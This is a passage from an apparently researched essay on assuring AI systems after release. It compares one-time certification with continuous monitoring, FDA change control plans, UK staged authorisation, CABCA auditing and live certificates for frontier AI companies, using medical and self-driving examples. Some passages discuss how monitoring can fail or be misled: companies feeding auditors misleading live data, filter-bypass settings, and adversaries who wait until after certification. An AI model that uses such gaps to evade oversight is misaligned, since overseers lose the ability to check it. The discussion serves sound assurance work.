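Leveson's later work supports only part of the case for continuous convergence. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that engineers should design safety in from the beginning, because changes to a complex finished system are very likely to cause new problems. Every correction to an AI system is such a change, which is a good reason to test corrections before relying on them.

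In *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (2010), Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, names four abilities an organisation needs to keep working when conditions change: responding to what happens, monitoring for signs of trouble, learning from experience and anticipating what may come later. The correction loop covers the first three fairly well, but it has no step for anticipation, such as asking the radiology department which scanners it plans to buy next year. Hollnagel thought that very few organisations put serious effort into anticipation.

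He also wanted monitoring to rely on leading indicators, which give warning before something goes wrong. A count of missed bleeds is a lagging indicator, because it rises only after the software has missed one. To find leading indicators, Leveson proposes writing down the assumptions on which a design's safety depends and watching for any that stop being true. For the triage software, one assumption might be that all the scans come from the kinds of scanner used in the original test.

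Hollnagel's claim that a resilient organisation must also be safe is less convincing. He reasons that if more things go right, fewer go wrong. But triage software could get more scans right overall while missing more bleeds, because most scans show no bleed. Leveson (2020) also criticises Hollnagel, writing in *Safety III* that his account of conventional safety engineering bears little or no resemblance to what engineers have done for at least 70 years. But the two agree that an organisation has to keep working at safety after a system goes into use.

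### What tests before release miss

The strongest reason to keep measuring is that nobody can foresee every use. Leveson gives the example of implanted pacemakers, whose designers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began implanting pacemakers in children, which meant redoing the safety analysis. A pacemaker has only one function, whereas office workers can ask a general-purpose AI model for almost anything. *AI Assurance* concludes that testing such systems can reduce uncertainty but cannot certify that they are correct. It treats a single good result as weak evidence, and consistently good results over several weeks as much stronger evidence. The paper, from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, bases its argument on how the models work rather than on a trial.

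A system's behaviour also depends on surroundings that its developer does not control. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded while operators were restarting it after maintenance. Leveson recounts that tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid the operators used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the tests. Everyone involved still believed a runaway reaction was impossible, although the new catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants.

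Certification could have dealt with this too, if somebody had enforced a rule requiring new tests after every change. Continuous measurement has a clearer advantage when nobody knows about a change, as with unannounced model updates. It also helps when changes come too often for repeated approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that an AI agent's environment can change unpredictably between sessions or even during them.

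Rules can fall behind as well. Rasmussen reported that American regulators typically took six to ten years to develop detailed safety rules, and that lawmakers had responded by giving employers a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. The people on site then had to work out what the duty meant for their own machines.

Attackers are another reason to keep monitoring, since they can change their methods after a fixed defence has passed its test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who waits until the system is certified, whereas monitoring that can revoke permission limits the harm.

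Some facts about how a system works in real use can't be learned beforehand. The mammography researchers, for example, learned that their threshold was out of date only when they ran the software at the London screening sites.

### A scheme for agents built by office workers

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) applies these ideas to agents that employees without engineering training build for themselves. These employees can connect a language model to company files and other software with little or no code. The resulting agent looks like a simple office tool, such as a spreadsheet, but it can stop working properly when a model changes, a password expires or a colleague moves a folder. The paper describes one such agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When somebody asked how the department would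 find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody knew.

Under Levy and Berger's scheme, the employee registers the agent and states its task, its owner, how much depends on it and what a good result looks like. The scheme uses this information to produce a dependency map, which lists everything the agent needs to work. This includes models, prompts, files, permissions, schedules and other software, as well as the people or programs that use the agent's output.

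The next step is a readiness contract, which sets the minimum conditions for treating the agent as fit to use. The paper's example is an agent that extracts information from technical documents. It is ready if:

- it can reach the source documents and their search index
- typical searches return current and relevant material
- its tools run and return the expected fields
- its output has the right structure and all the required fields
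- it has a current owner and somebody to whom problems can go.

Automatic checks test these conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes, such as a model update. Each check records what failed, how serious the failure is, how good the evidence is and what to do about it. If little depends on the agent, the record may go only to its owner. If the agent is part of regular work, the record of a failure should also go to an administrator, who may restrict the agent's use until it meets the contract again.

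The contract is an acceptable range that a lawyer or an accountant could help to write. But it mostly covers whether the agent has what it needs, so an agent could meet all five conditions and still copy the wrong figure from the right document. Levy and Berger accept this. They aim to catch breakdowns early, not to prove that an agent's answers are correct. However, their wider list of checks includes running typical prompts and comparing the results with what the owner expects, which would catch some wrong answers.

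There is little evidence for the scheme so far. Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor, a customised version of ChatGPT, and tested it on six scenarios they had written. In one, a source document was missing, and in another the agent had no valid owner. The auditor reached the expected conclusion in all six. It also reported "unknown" when it lacked the evidence to decide, which is useful because a monitoring tool that treats missing data as a sign that all is well is worse than none. But six scenarios cannot show how many real faults the auditor would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. The prototype runs continuously only if somebody connects it to a scheduler. And because it runs on a language model, it can drift like the agents it checks, so it needs monitoring too.

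Levy and Berger also note that in any such scheme, frequent checks shorten the detection delay but cost more and produce more noise. They recommend light checks for informal tools and strict ones for agents that do legal, financial or engineering work.

### The public as test subjects

Critics of continuous convergence say that it experiments on the public. Researchers running a drug trial normally need the patients' consent, but a hospital that is still adjusting its triage software might not tell patients it is doing so. If the software misses a patient's bleed in its first month, the harm to that patient provides the evidence that protects later ones.

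Certification does not entirely avoid this problem, because an approved system can still have unknown faults. If nobody measures the system in use, people suffer from those faults and nobody learns from them. Developers can run a system in the background, as the mammography researchers did, to collect a good deal of evidence before they expose anyone. But doctors do not see the results, so this method cannot show how they would react to them.

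The objection does rule out a careless version of continuous convergence, in which a developer releases a poor system and relies on the loop to improve it. Burgess could say that a computer's starting state hardly matters if software can always repair it. But a stroke patient has to live with the consequences of an AI system's starting state, so the system needs to be within the acceptable range, as far as anyone can tell, before it affects any patient.

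How much people can responsibly learn from failures also depends on the kind of failure. Rasmussen divided hazards into three groups. Minor workplace injuries are common enough that a company can count them to see whether its safety is improving. Hotel fires and train collisions are rarer, and industries have become safer by studying each one. A nuclear meltdown is so harmful that engineers can't wait for one to happen before learning how to prevent it. They have to predict how it might happen, build several independent defences, and check during operation that each still works.

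A team can therefore measure continuously without waiting for harm if it measures the defences. A hospital, for example, could send test scans through the software every day to confirm that a flag appears. The objection still applies when the people who bear the errors gain nothing from the system. A job applicant rejected by a faulty tool doesn't benefit when the next applicant is treated more fairly, and may never find out that the employer was still adjusting the tool.

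### Limits that move to fit the system

The gap between a system and its acceptable range can close because the system improves or because somebody widens the range. Suppose the triage software misses 7 per cent of bleeds, and the hospital responds by raising its limit from 5 to 8 per cent, calling the old figure unrealistic. The next monitoring report will show no problem, although patients are no safer.

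Rasmussen's theory gives a reason to expect this, because the pressures that push people towards a boundary can also change where they think it is. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the theory into a computer simulation in which pressure for better performance shifts the boundary of acceptable performance until the organisation runs a very high risk of catastrophe. The simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how common it is. Even *Non-termination*, a forum post that argues for managing AI risk indefinitely instead of trying to solve it, predicts that approval will become a ritual and that regulatory limits will shift under economic and political pressure.

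One safeguard is to decide what the consequences will be before the results come in. *R-BED* requires the record of each authorisation to state the conditions that would invalidate it and the monitoring that would detect them, and it treats an expired authorisation as no authorisation. But the adopting organisation chooses and justifies its own thresholds, so a hospital can still set generous limits at the start.

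A hospital could make this harder by tying its limits to something outside the software's performance, such as a requirement that patients with bleeds wait no longer than they did before it bought the product. It could also let the monitoring team tighten a limit on its own but require approval from someone outside the department to loosen one, and publish the old and new limits with the reason for the change. A slower flag may be acceptable if, for example, a new treatment gives doctors more time to act. But if the software cannot meet a limit, that is a reason to restrict or withdraw it rather than to make patients accept more missed bleeds.

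If an organisation discovers that somebody has corrupted its limits, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that, besides correcting them for the future, it find every safety assessment that relied on the corrupted criteria, cancel the conclusions and reassess the system against independent criteria.

Certification has an advantage here, because a company cannot quietly change a limit that an outside authority has set. But the authority still has to enforce it. Before the Moerdijk explosion, Dutch regulators relied on companies to identify their own shortcomings. According to Leveson, the regulators' annual inspections were mainly to check that the right documents existed, with a few spot checks, and the regulators excused conduct by Shell that they might have treated as violations.

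## The case for approvals that are staged, conditional or kept up to date

The regulators responsible for the Moerdijk plant had authority over Shell but little current evidence about its reactor. A hospital that monitors its own triage software has current evidence about it, but can also loosen its own limits. A third position tries to avoid both weaknesses by requiring an outside body to approve the system and making that approval depend on evidence that keeps coming in after people start to use it.

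An ordinary approval stands until it expires or somebody shows that the system has become unsafe. Under a conditional approval, the maker has to keep showing that the system is fit for purpose, and loses some or all of its permission if it can't. A regulator can also expand the permission as evidence accumulates. A regulator that would refuse to allow an unproven system in every hospital might allow it in three, with a radiologist checking every result.

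Four designs apply this idea in different ways.

| Design | Who decides | What prompts a review | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predetermined change control plan, for US medical devices | The FDA approves the plan, and the maker then tests each change | The maker wants to change the device | The maker cannot release the change without a new application |
| Staged authorisation, for health care in the UK | The medical regulator | Evidence from supervised use | The system does not get wider permission, and the regulator may take action against the maker |
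| Continuous auditing under the CABCA specification | The company itself, or an outside certification body | A date, a change to the system or a bad measurement | The company corrects the system, and the certification body reconsiders the certificate |
| Live certificates, for developers of the most capable AI models | Independent auditors | A date, a major event or an automatic alert | The auditors' finding lapses until they have checked again |

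The FDA already approves change control plans, and companies can adopt CABCA voluntarily. The other two are still proposals, although the UK government has accepted the one for health care.

### Earlier proposals for dynamic certification

The idea is older than today's AI products. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), John Rushby noted that assessors traditionally wanted to see the finished software and all the evidence before approving anything. But some software isn't fully configured until it starts up or is already running. Rushby proposed leaving part of the certification until then. The developer would write the assurance case in advance, and monitors in the running system would check the claims that nobody could establish beforehand.

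*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2023) treats a certificate as a list of permitted uses, each paired with a context, that people revise as they learn more about the system. A delivery robot might start with permission to carry parcels on a university campus in daylight. If it does well, the regulator could add the campus at night, and later the city's pavements. If it starts to slip in the rain, the regulator could withdraw permission for wet days without banning the robot.

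### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new application before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI products, because their makers often want to retrain them on new data. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA suggested letting the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application, and then make the changes in the plan without applying again. Congress put this into law in December 2022.

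The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA issued the current edition of this guidance, which is not legally binding, in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes that the maker wants to be free to make, and the performance that the changed device must reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It also sets the pass mark for each test.
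- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep the risks under control.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and must be satisfied about every change the plan lists. The maker then decides for itself whether an update has passed. It must record the result, and the FDA expects it to tell users about changes that affect them.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan allows this if the false alarm rate falls significantly and the software's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

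The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original device catches 90 per cent of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. The maker then has to show that the new version catches more than 88 per cent, after allowing for chance. If the new version catches a share *p* of *n* emergencies in the test, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for its true sensitivity starts at

*p* − 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

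A version that catches 900 of 1,000 emergencies and one that catches 180 of 200 both have a sensitivity of 90 per cent in the test. The first passes because its interval starts at 88.1 per cent, but the second fails because its interval starts at 85.8 per cent. (This treats the original device's 90 per cent as exact. Uncertainty about that figure would make the test harder to pass.) A maker with too little data therefore can't use its plan, even if the new version is just as good as the old one.

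The FDA then imagines a different result, in which the retrained software has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the maker notices that it can now predict that a patient will become unstable. This could be very useful in intensive care. The maker still needs a new application before it can sell the software for that purpose, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

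Another of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. Its maker retrains it for patients with a particular condition, as the plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard than the protocol's. This change also requires a new application. A maker that releases a significant change outside its plan without applying is generally breaking the law, and the FDA can seek an injunction or seize the devices.

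Makers have begun to update their systems under these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly identifies). The developers kept patients in the final test out of the training data. They also compared the new version with the previous one in subgroups of patients, to check that it was not meaningfully worse for any of them.

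A plan controls what the maker does to the device, but it may do little about changes in the hospital. If a new scanner makes the software less accurate, the plan may not require a new test, because the maker has not modified anything. The FDA suggests that makers consider how they will monitor real-world performance and when they would roll back an update. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found no continuous monitoring and no set level of drift that would lead to retraining in the public summaries for 34 radiology devices with plans. The full plans may contain more, because makers can leave trade secrets out of the public versions.

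Few makers use the plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues also found that the public record for 72 per cent of the plans included a list of changes, a test protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users.

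Dabek and colleagues think the low uptake may be a missed opportunity to improve devices. Makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so they concluded that there must be other, unidentified barriers. Timing may partly explain the low uptake, since the FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024. In the radiology review, 22 of the 34 devices had received clearance in 2025. A plan is also useful only to a maker that intends to make significant changes and can specify them in advance. The low number leaves researchers with few updates from which to learn whether the plans protect patients, but it does not mean that the plans work badly.

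### A learner's permit for medical AI

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) wants new medical AI to be authorised in stages. The UK's medical regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up this independent group in September 2025, and the group published its recommendations a year later. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), doctors would first use a new model under close supervision and within tight limits. Learner drivers in Britain similarly practise on public roads with an experienced driver beside them. If the model proved safe and effective in real use, the MHRA would give it fuller authorisation.

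According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, hospitals or clinics hosting the supervised stage would have to demonstrate "AI readiness", put extra risk controls in place and gather evidence towards full authorisation. Readiness means having the technology, management and skills to use AI safely. For the triage software, the first stage might involve three hospitals, with a second radiologist reading every scan within 15 minutes. The MHRA could then allow more hospitals to use it, but drop the second reading only after the software had handled a set number of bleeds.

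The Commission recommends that monitoring of AI devices continue after full authorisation, throughout their working lives, and wants makers to report on performance more regularly. The public could look up a device's safety record. The MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers, including fines for makers that break the rules. Contracts between makers and hospitals would set out each side's duties, so that doctors and nurses do not bear all the responsibility once a device is in use.

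Makers of many AI products place them in the lowest-risk class themselves and simply register them, so the regulator knows little about their risks and benefits. HTN reports that the Commission also thinks some of these products may need more oversight before anyone uses them. Staged authorisation would achieve little if makers could avoid it by placing their products in the lowest-risk class.

Members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare had reservations about early access when they discussed it in March. The commission's *Summary minutes* (2026) record agreement that "AI readiness" and "novel" AI first needed definitions. Members also said that early access should not reduce makers' responsibility to show that their systems are safe and improve patients' outcomes. Otherwise, a maker might treat the supervised stage as a replacement for its own tests. But members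 also considered the view that work should not stall during the search for a single perfect scheme.

The government replied on 6 October in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). It accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which it and AI developers test ways to regulate new products. This phase will focus on monitoring after release. Accepting the recommendations does not itself create the new pathway. The government described its decision as a commitment to "developing" a new approach, according to Bone's *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report* (2026).

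Staged authorisation reduces the number of people at risk from an unproven system, but the first patients still bear more risk than later ones and depend mainly on close supervision for protection. Like continuous convergence, staged authorisation is open to the objection that it experiments on the public, although the regulator at least decides how large the experiment is and when it must stop. The Commission heard that patients want to know when doctors use AI in their care. During the supervised stage, doctors should arguably also tell them that the system does not have full approval.

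### Certificates that depend on live measurements

Continuous auditing-based conformity assessment (CABCA) is a specification from ETSI, a European standards organisation. Help Net Security describes the assessment as running alongside the AI system, using measurements that software collects automatically.

The assessor first has to turn each requirement into something a computer can measure. Suppose a hospital requires its triage software to work reliably for all adult patients. The assessor might translate this into a time limit for each result, a range for the flag rate on each type of scanner, and a maximum miss rate for patients above and below 65. Software then collects the figures and compares them with the limits, on a schedule or after an event such as a model update. The company can use the results to assess itself. It can also send them to an outside body, which keeps the certificate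 in force as long as the results support it.

The certificate can then be based on last week's figures instead of a two-year-old test. But some requirements are hard to turn into measurements. Software cannot calculate the miss rate without radiologists' help, and human oversight is even harder to measure. A computer can count how often radiologists overrule the software, but a low count could mean either that the software is usually right or that nobody is checking it. A certificate based on this count could be as misleading as Leveson's valve indicator.

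An assessor who uses many measurements also has to allow for bad luck. Suppose a healthy system has a 5 per cent chance of crossing each limit in a given month, purely by chance. If there are 20 independent measurements, the chance that at least one crosses its limit is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Even with nothing wrong, the system would trigger an alert in about two months out of three. Wider limits that cut the chance of a false alert to 1 per cent for each measurement would reduce this to about 18 per cent of months, but real faults would then take longer to show up. It makes more sense for a single bad figure to start an investigation than to suspend the certificate. The certification body could suspend it if the bad results continue or if one is very serious.

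CABCA may be most useful as a source of evidence for other schemes. European law still calls for an assessment at one point in time, so a company that sells a high-risk system would probably need one even if it used CABCA. CABCA's automatic measurements could help the company with the monitoring that the AI Act requires afterwards.

### Findings with conditions attached

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Outside auditors would get access to confidential information, check a company's claims about safety and security, and publish their conclusions. They would examine the whole company, because harm can come from a stolen model or from a system that only the company's own staff use.

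An accurate conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Suppose auditors find that a company's filter blocks nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks. They might state that this holds only for the current model and only while all traffic goes through the filter. When the company releases its next model, the finding lapses, and customers can't rely on it until the auditors test the filter again.

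A certificate made up of such findings is a live certificate, which can be flagged, downgraded or suspended when its conditions change. Customers could learn from a flag that the company has released a new model and that tests are under way. A downgraded certificate might no longer cover cyberattacks but still cover the company's protection of user data. The certificate would be suspended if the auditors could no longer vouch for any of it.

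Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of reviews to the speed at which things change:

- Auditors would periodically make a deep assessment of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions and how seriously its staff take safety.
- A major event, such as a new release or a serious incident, would lead to its own review.
- Automatic monitoring would cover things that change quickly, such as the settings of a system and the way a model responds to customers' software.

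If auditors visit at regular intervals of length *T*, the average delay between a change at a random moment and the next visit is *T*/2. With an annual audit, the average delay is six months, which may be tolerable for a gradual decline in safety culture but is far too long for a wrong setting that lets users bypass a filter. An automatic daily check would cut the average delay to 12 hours, but interviewing a company's managers every day is impractical.

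The monitoring also has to be hard to fake. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which range partly by how much auditors must trust the company, from relying heavily on its information to being able to rule out any deception serious enough to matter. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Until they are, a company might be able to mislead its auditors through a live data feed as well as through a written report.

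Private auditors cannot take a model off the market, so the effect of a lapsed finding depends on how others respond. An insurer might raise its price, or a government might refuse to buy the product. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, especially for areas such as health and defence. They also want a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Some contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, which might gain business from these recommendations. The proposal draws on audits in other industries, and there is no record yet of auditors letting findings about a leading AI company lapse in this way.

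### The first assessment remains

A system that is checked continuously still needs a full assessment at the start. A hospital can't tell whether its triage software has become worse unless somebody has established how well it worked before and decided which errors matter. If the initial requirements for CABCA leave out one kind of bleed, the automatic measurements will leave it out every week. Bloomfield and Rushby's point that aircraft accidents come from wrong requirements applies just as much when a computer checks those requirements continuously.

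A change control plan makes the first assessment longer, because the FDA has to consider future versions as well as the present one. The maker does this extra work so that it can update the product faster later. That is a poor trade for a small firm that does not know whether its product will sell, let alone how it will want to change it in three years.

Of the four designs, only staged authorisation clearly makes the first step easier. It does this by letting patients encounter the system sooner, so the regulator needs a minimum standard for entry to the supervised stage. For the triage software, this could include good results on old scans and a few weeks of running in the background at each of the first hospitals. Some evidence will still be missing at entry. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on an earlier phase of the MHRA's programme, concludes that controlled tests do not reproduce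 real-world performance well enough on their own. This supports using a supervised stage in addition to controlled tests.

### Which changes should prompt a review?

Regulators have not agreed on which changes matter enough to reopen an approval. In the EU, changes that the provider planned in its first assessment are exempt from the rule on substantial modification. But as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, the law does not specify how much detail the provider has to give. One company might write only that it will "retrain the model periodically", while another might specify the tests, the hospitals that will supply the data, and the largest acceptable fall in accuracy for any age group. An assessor would have little to judge in the first description because it could cover almost anything.

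The UK has not settled the matter either. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists change control plans and monitoring after release among the challenges that the programme's pilot found "critical and unresolved". At their March meeting, members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare asked whether one plan could cover a whole category of technology. They also wanted to build monitoring into the plans, which would help with the new-scanner problem.

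Regulators have made some progress towards common rules. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has agreed on principles for change control plans and on what makers should put in them. The principles are for regulators to consider when they write their own rules, so the rules may still differ between countries.

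Generative AI, which produces text or images, makes the problem harder. The intensive care software has one task, so its maker can say in advance what better performance would look like. A model that answers doctors' questions may improve on heart disease and get worse on drug doses in the same update, and nobody can list in advance every question it will be asked. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for views, in a discussion paper, on how to evaluate generative AI devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

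Approvals should not rely on a single kind of trigger for review. A rule triggered only by changes to the product would miss the problem in Schnurr's hospital, where one vendor's recalibration disrupts another vendor's alarms. Measuring the alarms could catch that problem, but only after they had become less reliable. Fixed review dates catch changes too gradual to cross a limit in any one month. An approval could combine all three, with a quick check for a small change and a full review for a new purpose or a new group of patients. The maker should not be the only one to decide which changes are small.

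### Approvals that nobody withdraws

A provisional approval protects people only if somebody is prepared to end it, and ending it can take years. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker carry out another trial. The results came in 2019 and showed no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the maker contested this, and doctors could still prescribe the drug until the FDA withdrew the approval in 2023, about four years after the trial results. One case can't show how often such delays happen.

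The same could happen with AI. A hospital that has used triage software for three years may have reorganised its night shifts around it. The maker will say that the drop in the latest figures is temporary, and some doctors will agree. A regulator that ends the approval will face complaints immediately, while the patients it protects may never know that the software put them at risk.

An expiry date helps because the regulator then has to decide to extend the permission rather than decide to end it. A supervised stage could end automatically after 12 months unless the maker had supplied the evidence. The regulator should also say at the start what evidence would be enough, since otherwise it can extend the stage each year because the results look promising. Change control plans do not expire automatically in this way. If a planned update fails its test, the maker keeps selling the old version,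 even though that version may also have become less accurate since the FDA approved it.

An automatic end to permission is credible only if people can manage without the system. The hospital would need enough radiologists to read scans in time without the software's flags, and would need to practise doing so. Otherwise, switching the software off could harm more patients than leaving it on, and the regulator would have good reason to grant another extension. A system is much easier to withdraw from three hospitals than from a hundred, so a regulator should ask for the strongest evidence before it lets the system spread.

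## How long the evidence behind an approval stays valid

Certification works only if the test results stay true of the system people are using. Critics say the results soon go out of date, because makers update the software and the hospitals, roads and users around it change. They have good examples, but the causes differ, and in some cases the evidence was already inadequate when the system was approved.

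### What a run without failures can show

The best result a test can have is no failures. Recall that a tester needs about 3/*p* failure-free uses to be 95 per cent confident that a system's failure rate is below *p*. The 3 comes from setting the chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

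*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A run of *n* trials without a failure therefore puts an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. *R-BED* gives exact counts, such as 29 clean trials for a limit of 1 in 10 and 299 for 1 in 100. Because this is only an upper limit, the tester can't tell whether a system with 299 clean trials fails once in 200 uses or once in a million.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. The table gives the distances for three kinds of failure, and the time 100 cars would need to cover them if they drove day and night at an average of 25 miles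 an hour.

| Failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed to match it | Miles needed to show a 20 per cent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million (12.5 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million (2 months) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million (1 month) | 65 million (3 years) |

The last column is for a test in which some failures may occur. If the cars really are 20 per cent safer, the test has an 80 per cent chance of showing it.

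Kalra and Paddock describe the 275 million miles as a lower bound. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about crashes before release but very little about deaths. Waymo's driverless cars reached about 275 million miles only in 2026, years after they began carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show the cars were safe enough, and that regulators could not take a "one-shot approach". They recommended pilot studies, other kinds of testing, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

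### When a change restarts the count

The 3/*n* rule assumes that all *n* trials tested the same system under the same conditions. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that the RAND calculation assumes no change in the car or in how people use it, including the roads and the pattern of driving.

Each new version of the driving software starts with no miles of its own. Suppose the developer updates the software every month and restarts the count each time. The fleet of 100 cars drives 1.8 million miles in a month, so even if nobody ever dies, the developer can only show that the death rate is below about 167 per 100 million miles, or about 150 times the human rate.

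Starting from zero is often too strict, though. Millions of miles of safe braking remain relevant after a fix to the car's radio. If engineers can show that an update multiplies the failure rate by at most *r*, then *n* clean miles with the old version limit the new version's rate to about 3*r*/*n*. With 275 million clean miles and an update that at most doubles the risk, the limit is about 2.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

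Engineers can't get the value of *r* from the old miles. They might get it by running both versions on the same recorded journeys, or by designing the car so that the changed part cannot affect the brakes. It is harder to find for a retrained machine-learning model, because retraining can alter the model's response to any input. The newer version of the Norwegian mammography software gave its top score to more cancers overall, but 11 cancers lost that score.

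*Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Britto, 2026) suggests keeping the evidence whose assumptions still hold after a change and discarding the rest. *R-BED* turns a similar idea into rules. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on and how much it depends on each. If somebody replaces a model, a test that depended critically on the old one no longer counts. A test that depended on it less needs repeating, and one that depended on it only slightly needs a quick review. Tests of a separate program that blocks refunds above a fixed limit could stay valid without either.

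Neither proposal has a record of use. Their obvious weakness is that somebody has to know what the evidence depends on. If the list of dependencies is blank, *R-BED* requires a new test after any change bigger than a patch. This rule doesn't help when the list names four of five dependencies, because the list then looks complete. At the Moerdijk plant, everybody kept relying on the old safety tests after the catalyst's composition had changed. *R-BED* also does not model the combined effect of many small patches, and leaves each organisation to set its own limit on them.

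### The same model in another hospital

Evidence can also fail to apply because the software is being used in a new place. The best-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an electronic health records supplier, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an outside test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, published in 2021.

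They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay.

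Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced this to how Epic had defined sepsis and dated its onset, whereas critics of certification often treat it as good evidence that failed in a new setting. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by spotting patients whom doctors are already treating. Singh's team used a clinical definition and left out scores from patients whose doctors had acted before the alert. Epic's analysis, which he said was not wrong, measured something of little use to a hospital and would have been just as unhelpful on the day of release.

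There is better evidence that the setting matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Different definitions could again explain some of that spread, but the first version's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 when Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied one definition at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

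By then, Epic had released a second version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version trains on each hospital's own records, whereas the first used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. Wong and colleagues found that the second version did better than the first at all four health systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. These figures exclude the 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis patients who met the criteria within an hour of evaluation and had no blood count yet.

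Even with local training, results from one hospital were not safe to use in another. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, whereas Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients. Organisations may also keep using an old product after better evidence appears. In August 2025, more than 100 were still using the first version.

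A hospital that tests the sepsis model locally before turning on its alerts is certifying it on a small scale. The sepsis case is therefore a strong argument against approving software once for all hospitals, but a weaker one against approving it before use.

### Faults that were there from the start

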